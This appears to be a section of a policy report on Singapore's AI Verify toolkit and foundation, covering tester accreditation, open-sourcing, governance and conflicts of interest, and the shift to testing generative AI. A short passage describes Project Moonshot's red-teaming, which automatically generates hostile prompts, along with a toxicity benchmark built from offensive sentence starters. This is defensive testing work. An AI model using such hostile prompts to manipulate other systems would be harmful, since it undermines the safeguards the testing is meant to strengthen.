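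The foundation checks each firm's technical skill, finances, track record and capacity, and charges no fee. It compares the firm's testing services with guidelines such as the Starter Kit, so firms are now assessed partly on lessons from the 2025 pilot. Accreditation lasts 12 months and covers only the kinds of testing the firm has shown it can do. It does not cover audits of a company's governance, which are closer to AI Verify's process checks.

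Accreditation makes it harder for an unqualified firm to pass as an expert, but the AI Verify Foundation has ties to the industry it assesses. Resaro, which it accredited, is one of its nine premier members, alongside IMDA and companies such as Google and Microsoft. There is no sign that Resaro received favourable treatment, and the foundation accredited four other firms on the same day. Customers who rely on the accreditation should still know about the connection.

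The officials who planned the pilot in 2022 also wanted certification bodies that would approve outside testers' reports and certify claims about AI models. The new programme accredits only the testers. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* states that accreditation does not guarantee that an AI system is safe, and that the organisation buying the test remains responsible for deciding which risks to accept.

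## Why did Singapore open the code and create a foundation in June 2023?

The pilot ended on 7 June 2023, when Teo announced at the ATxAI conference that Singapore was opening AI Verify's code to everyone and launching the AI Verify Foundation. ChatGPT had come out half a year earlier. Teo (2023), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, joked that a year before the conference, people might have guessed ChatGPT was a dating app.

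The government's first stated reason was that little was known about how to test AI. In the launch release, IMDA described the testing technology as "still nascent" and said it wanted to bring in experts from industry and research. Teo said that effective safeguards would take time and good research to discover. IBM had reached a similar view during the pilot.

IMDA also doubted that it could do the work by itself. The AI Verify Foundation still says on its website that "we cannot develop AI testing alone". Generative AI made the shortage of expertise worse. Officials thought that principles such as fairness and transparency also applied to generative AI, but their software could not measure either in a chatbot. They hoped outside developers would extend the software.

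These reasons justify opening the code more clearly than creating a foundation. IMDA could have put the software on GitHub, the main website for sharing code, and accepted improvements from anyone without a foundation. But the foundation also gave companies a formal say in what came next, which gave them a reason to lend their engineers. Singapore, in turn, gained a list of well-known supporters for its attempt to influence international standards, an aim IMDA put in the headline of its press release.

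### What opening the code changed

The measurement libraries were already open source, but until June 2023 only registered participants could use IMDA's own software, which connected the libraries, recorded the process checks and wrote the report. IMDA then published this software on GitHub under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and sell it as long as they keep the copyright notices and mark any files they change.

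Outsiders could now read how the toolkit calculates a fairness gap and look for mistakes. Consultants could build the toolkit into audits they sell. Developers could add a test as a plugin, a separate component, without rewriting the rest of the toolkit. Veritas, the central bank's toolkit for financial firms, was added to AI Verify as a plugin in April 2025. PyPI's *aiverify-foundation*, the foundation's page on a site that distributes Python software, lists 13 packages, several of which contain a single test.

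The AI Verify Foundation's membership charter requires contributors to offer new code under the same licence and to certify where it came from. But members keep the rights to anything they create with the open code, so a bank could write a plugin for its own loan models without sharing the plugin or its test results.

### The version of June 2023

The new version covered more principles and slightly more kinds of model than the MVP.

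| | May 2022 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could use it | Companies that registered | Anyone |
| Principles with process checks | 8 | 11 |
| Principles with technical tests | 3 | The same 3 |
| Models | Two-category classifiers and regression models | Also classifiers with more than two categories |
| Data | Tables, with limited support for images | Most tables and images |
| Generative AI | No | No |

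The toolkit could test only models built with supervised learning, in which a developer trains a model on examples that include the right answers. By about the start of 2024 it had seven technical tests: three for explainability, two for fairness and two for robustness. One of the explainability tests, the partial dependence plot, varies a single feature, such as income, and charts how the model's average prediction changes. One of the robustness tests checks whether the model still recognises images after they have been corrupted.

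Three pilot companies described their experience at the launch conference, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Asia Tech x Artificial Intelligence (ATxAI) 2023* (2023). IBM said the toolkit had produced a report on its model in 15 minutes. UBS tried AI Verify on an internal model that predicts income. It found the process checklist comprehensive and said that staff without technical training could use the software. Singapore Airlines recommended the toolkit as a starting point for self-assessment. These were invited speakers at the host's own event, and IBM's 15 minutes almost certainly excludes the time needed to collect documents for the process checks. Still, UBS's account suggests that the toolkit's packaging made testing easier for people who do not write code, who would find libraries such as AIF360 difficult to use.

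None of them had tested a generative model. In a leaflet, *AI Governance Testing Framework and Toolkit*, the foundation warned that the toolkit "cannot test generative AI/LLMs" (large language models). This is partly because the fairness test relies on a record of the right answers. If a manager asks a chatbot to write a reference for an employee, there is no single correct letter to compare the result with, and people may disagree about whether it is any good.

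### The discussion paper

On the day of the launch, IMDA also released *Generative AI*, a discussion paper it wrote with Aicadium, an AI company backed by Singapore's state-owned investment company, Temasek. *Generative AI* identified six risks: confident mistakes, leaks of private data, disinformation and cyber-attacks, copyright breaches, bias that spreads from one model to the applications built on it, and the difficulty of giving a model good instructions.

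IMDA and Aicadium proposed that model developers and the companies building on their models divide responsibility explicitly, as cloud providers and their customers do. Developers would publish standard information about each model, like the nutrition label on food. The two organisations also wanted independent testers to evaluate models, and thought no single organisation could write all the tests. Their precedent was cybersecurity, where companies already pay outsiders who find and report flaws.

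The paper was cautious about regulation, arguing that governments need working tests and standards before AI rules can be effective, and that most of these were still under development. IMDA added in a factsheet that Singapore did not intend to pass a general AI law at the time. The risks described in the paper became part of the case for a second voluntary framework, the AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024).

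### Missions and members

The foundation is a not-for-profit company. In *About the Foundation* it gives itself three missions:

- to foster a community that uses and develops testing frameworks, code, standards and best practices;
- to provide a neutral platform for sharing ideas and working together on testing and governing AI;
- to build a network of advocates and encourage wide use of AI testing through education, outreach and marketing.

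It has two classes of member, premier and general. It started with seven premier members and now has nine.

| Premier member | What it is | June 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Government agency | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Technology company that sells AI models and cloud services | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | Technology company that sells AI and AI governance software | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Technology company that sells AI and cloud services | Yes | Yes |
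| Red Hat | Open-source software company, owned by IBM | Yes | Yes |
| Salesforce | Seller of business software that includes AI | Yes | Yes |
| Aicadium | AI company backed by Temasek | Yes | No |
| AWS | Amazon's cloud business | No | Yes |
| Dell | Maker of computers and servers | No | Yes |
| Resaro | AI testing company | No | Yes |

The number of general members at launch is uncertain. It is more than 50 in Microsoft's copy of IMDA's press release and more than 60 in the copy that AAP carried. Chia (2023), in *Google, Microsoft and other tech giants form alliance with IMDA*, reported at least 60 members in all. The figures may differ because companies joined while IMDA was preparing the announcement. The general members included Adobe, DBS, Meta, Singapore Airlines and the Chinese AI company SenseTime.

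### Who controls the foundation?

IMDA announced that the premier members would "set strategic directions" for AI Verify. IMDA owns the foundation outright.

Each premier member appoints one representative to a governing committee and has one vote. General members have no vote. The representatives elect a chair, who breaks ties and can appoint additional non-voting people to the committee. Decisions require two-thirds of the premier members' representatives to be present and pass by simple majority. With nine premier members, the quorum is six, so four votes can pass a decision, but changing the charter takes six votes.

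On paper, then, the companies could outvote IMDA on the roadmap. But most of the committee's formal duties consist of "providing guidance", for example on strategy and membership. According to a footnote, premier and general members are not legally members of the company and have none of the rights that Singapore's Companies Act gives to company members. IMDA holds those rights as the owner. It would almost certainly prevail in a serious disagreement with the committee.

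People from IMDA also hold senior positions in the foundation. MLCommons (2024) identified Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of IMDA, as chair of the governing committee. Lee Wan Sie, the executive director in 2026, had worked on AI Verify at IMDA.

The charter sets no fees and contains no rules for the company's own board of directors. It leaves each member's rights and duties to a separate agreement with the foundation. Committee meetings are confidential unless the committee decides otherwise.

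There is a good practical case for this arrangement. The premier members employ many of the people who know how to test AI, and some of them build the models that need testing. They are more likely to use and contribute to a toolkit they helped plan. Public ownership gives the project a stable owner and stops any one company from taking it over. The open licence adds some protection because anyone who dislikes the committee's choices can develop their own version of the code, though without the AI Verify name or the government's backing.

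Aicadium stood to gain from the third-party testing it recommended to governments in the discussion paper. On the same day, in IMDA's *What the Premier Members of AI Verify Foundation have to say*, it said it was developing algorithmic audits and the capacity to run a third-party test lab, and called both an essential part of the AI industry. That interest is a reason to question its advice, though it doesn't prove the recommendation wrong.

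Makers of AI models, by contrast, would rather face tests that their products pass, and they vote on the order in which the foundation develops tests. IMDA and Aicadium argued that governments should wait for good tests before they regulate. If governments do wait, companies that influence how quickly tests are developed also gain some influence over when regulation comes.

IMDA has mixed interests of its own. In the discussion paper, it described its three roles as economic developer, regulator and "social leveller" that works to include everyone in the digital economy. Because IMDA wants technology companies to invest in Singapore, it may hesitate to embarrass them.

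No published evidence shows that a member has blocked or weakened a test. Outsiders would have trouble finding out, though, because the meetings are confidential.

"Neutral" reasonably describes the foundation as a meeting place for competitors, since Google, Microsoft and AWS have one vote each and none of them owns the code. The word is less accurate when the interests of companies that sell AI differ from those of the people their systems assess. No consumer group, trade union or university has a vote, although Salesforce's Kathy Baxter praised the foundation at the launch for not leaving decisions to "the same handful of individuals". The government had a precedent for including such groups, since Singapore's 2018 advisory council had included advocates of social and consumer interests.

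### A small community of contributors

Opening the code did not quickly produce the community that Singapore wanted. Around the start of 2024, the AI Verify project on GitHub had only 14 active contributors, excluding two automated accounts, and they changed the code infrequently. The foundation had more than 100 member organisations by then, so most members cannot have been writing code for the project.

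The toolkit's narrow range probably put some developers off. It accepted models from scikit-learn, TensorFlow, XGBoost and LightGBM, four widely used software libraries that are adequate for most work on data in tables. Teams working with language or forecasts over time would have found little to use. By then the toolkit could query a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, but the instructions covered little more than how to set up the connection.

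The foundation also had trouble explaining who AI Verify was for. It addressed developers, governance specialists and risk managers all at once, even though risk managers want to know what a result means and developers want to know how to rerun the tests automatically whenever a model changes. The three case studies on its website at the time, from IBM, Singapore Airlines and X0PA, contained few details about how the companies had installed the software or acted on the results.

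The design was better than it looks from these numbers. Before AI Verify, the free tools for testing models were mostly for data scientists, which left the people who built a model to judge whether it was fair. AI Verify let a company's risk department question that judgement without the model or data leaving the company. Its weakness was that few outsiders were helping to extend it, which was the reason Singapore had given for opening the code.

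### The move to generative AI

The foundation turned to generative AI within five months of its launch. In October 2023, the foundation and IMDA announced the Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox, which brought together model developers, application developers and outside testers. They also published a draft catalogue of ways to evaluate large language models. At that stage the initiative offered guidance and cooperation, but AI Verify's software still could not test such models.

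The software followed in May 2024 as Project Moonshot, a separate open-source toolkit for applications built on large language models. In *aiverify-moonshot*, the foundation describes the toolkit's two methods, benchmarking and red-teaming. Benchmarking puts a fixed set of questions to the application and scores the answers. Red-teaming tries to make the application behave in ways its designers did not intend, and Moonshot can generate some of the hostile prompts automatically.

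A benchmark in Moonshot is called a recipe. It combines a set of prompts with a measure for scoring the answers, and it can include a grading scale. In one recipe, the prompts are the beginnings of offensive sentences, which the application has to complete. A classifier then scores the toxicity of the answers. A score from 0 to 19 gets an A, and a score of 80 or more gets an E.

The letter grades went further than AI Verify, which still had no thresholds. But they do not settle which scores are acceptable, because this recipe divides the scale into five equal bands. A score of 15 would earn an A for both a chatbot for children and a writing tool for crime novelists, though parents might think 15 far too high for the chatbot.

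Moonshot's early partners and contributors included the data science company DataRobot, the telecoms company Singtel and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. MLCommons, an industry consortium that produces benchmarks, agreed to work with the foundation on safety tests, and Moonshot offered an early version of them. In *H2O.ai Collaborates with the AI Verify Foundation*, the AI company H2O.ai committed to contributing benchmarks and code.

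Some of the tests reflect local needs. Some benchmarks are in Tamil, one of Singapore's official languages. Another test includes a question about whether nasi lemak, a Malay dish of coconut rice, is an Indian dish with braised chicken. An American developer would be unlikely to write that question, which supports Singapore's argument for bringing in people from many places.

The AI Verify Foundation revised the written framework on 29 May 2025 to cover generative AI. The revised version keeps the 11 principles and lists 106 process checks, compared with 85 in the sample report of 2023. Safety has 17 checks, while explainability has only one. Companies can complete the checks for generative AI in a separate web tool that produces a summary report. The foundation also matched the framework to the G7's code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI, as well as the NIST and ISO texts.

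The AI Verify Foundation now describes the framework as having four elements: principles, outcomes, processes and evidence. The PDPC's 2021 plan also included metrics and thresholds. The two toolkits and the Starter Kit now cover measurement. The Starter Kit now addresses five risks, the four in its draft plus bias in decisions, and Moonshot contains the kit's main benchmarks. The foundation advises testers to report the statistical uncertainty of their results and to examine individual failures as well as the overall score.

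Much of the recent activity is testing real products. By May 2026, outside testers had examined 30 applications from 14 sectors through the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Real applications. Real testing. Real trust. Real impact* (2026). At Changi General Hospital, for instance, Guardrails AI tested a chatbot that junior doctors consult about diagnoses, treatment and doses. New members continue to join the foundation, including the software company SmartOSC and the casino resort Resorts World Sentosa.

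It is harder to tell how many people now work on the code. Good First Issue's *aiverify-foundation/moonshot*, a listing that copies figures from GitHub, showed 293 stars (users' bookmarks) and 57 forks (copies, often made in order to change the code) for Moonshot in December 2025. Those numbers are modest for a project meant for worldwide use. Developers had last updated that repository on 11 December 2025, but the foundation has since released a general version of Moonshot from another one, *moonshot-cicd*, so these figures may understate the work. Neither stars nor forks show how many companies run the tests, because anyone can download the software without telling the foundation.
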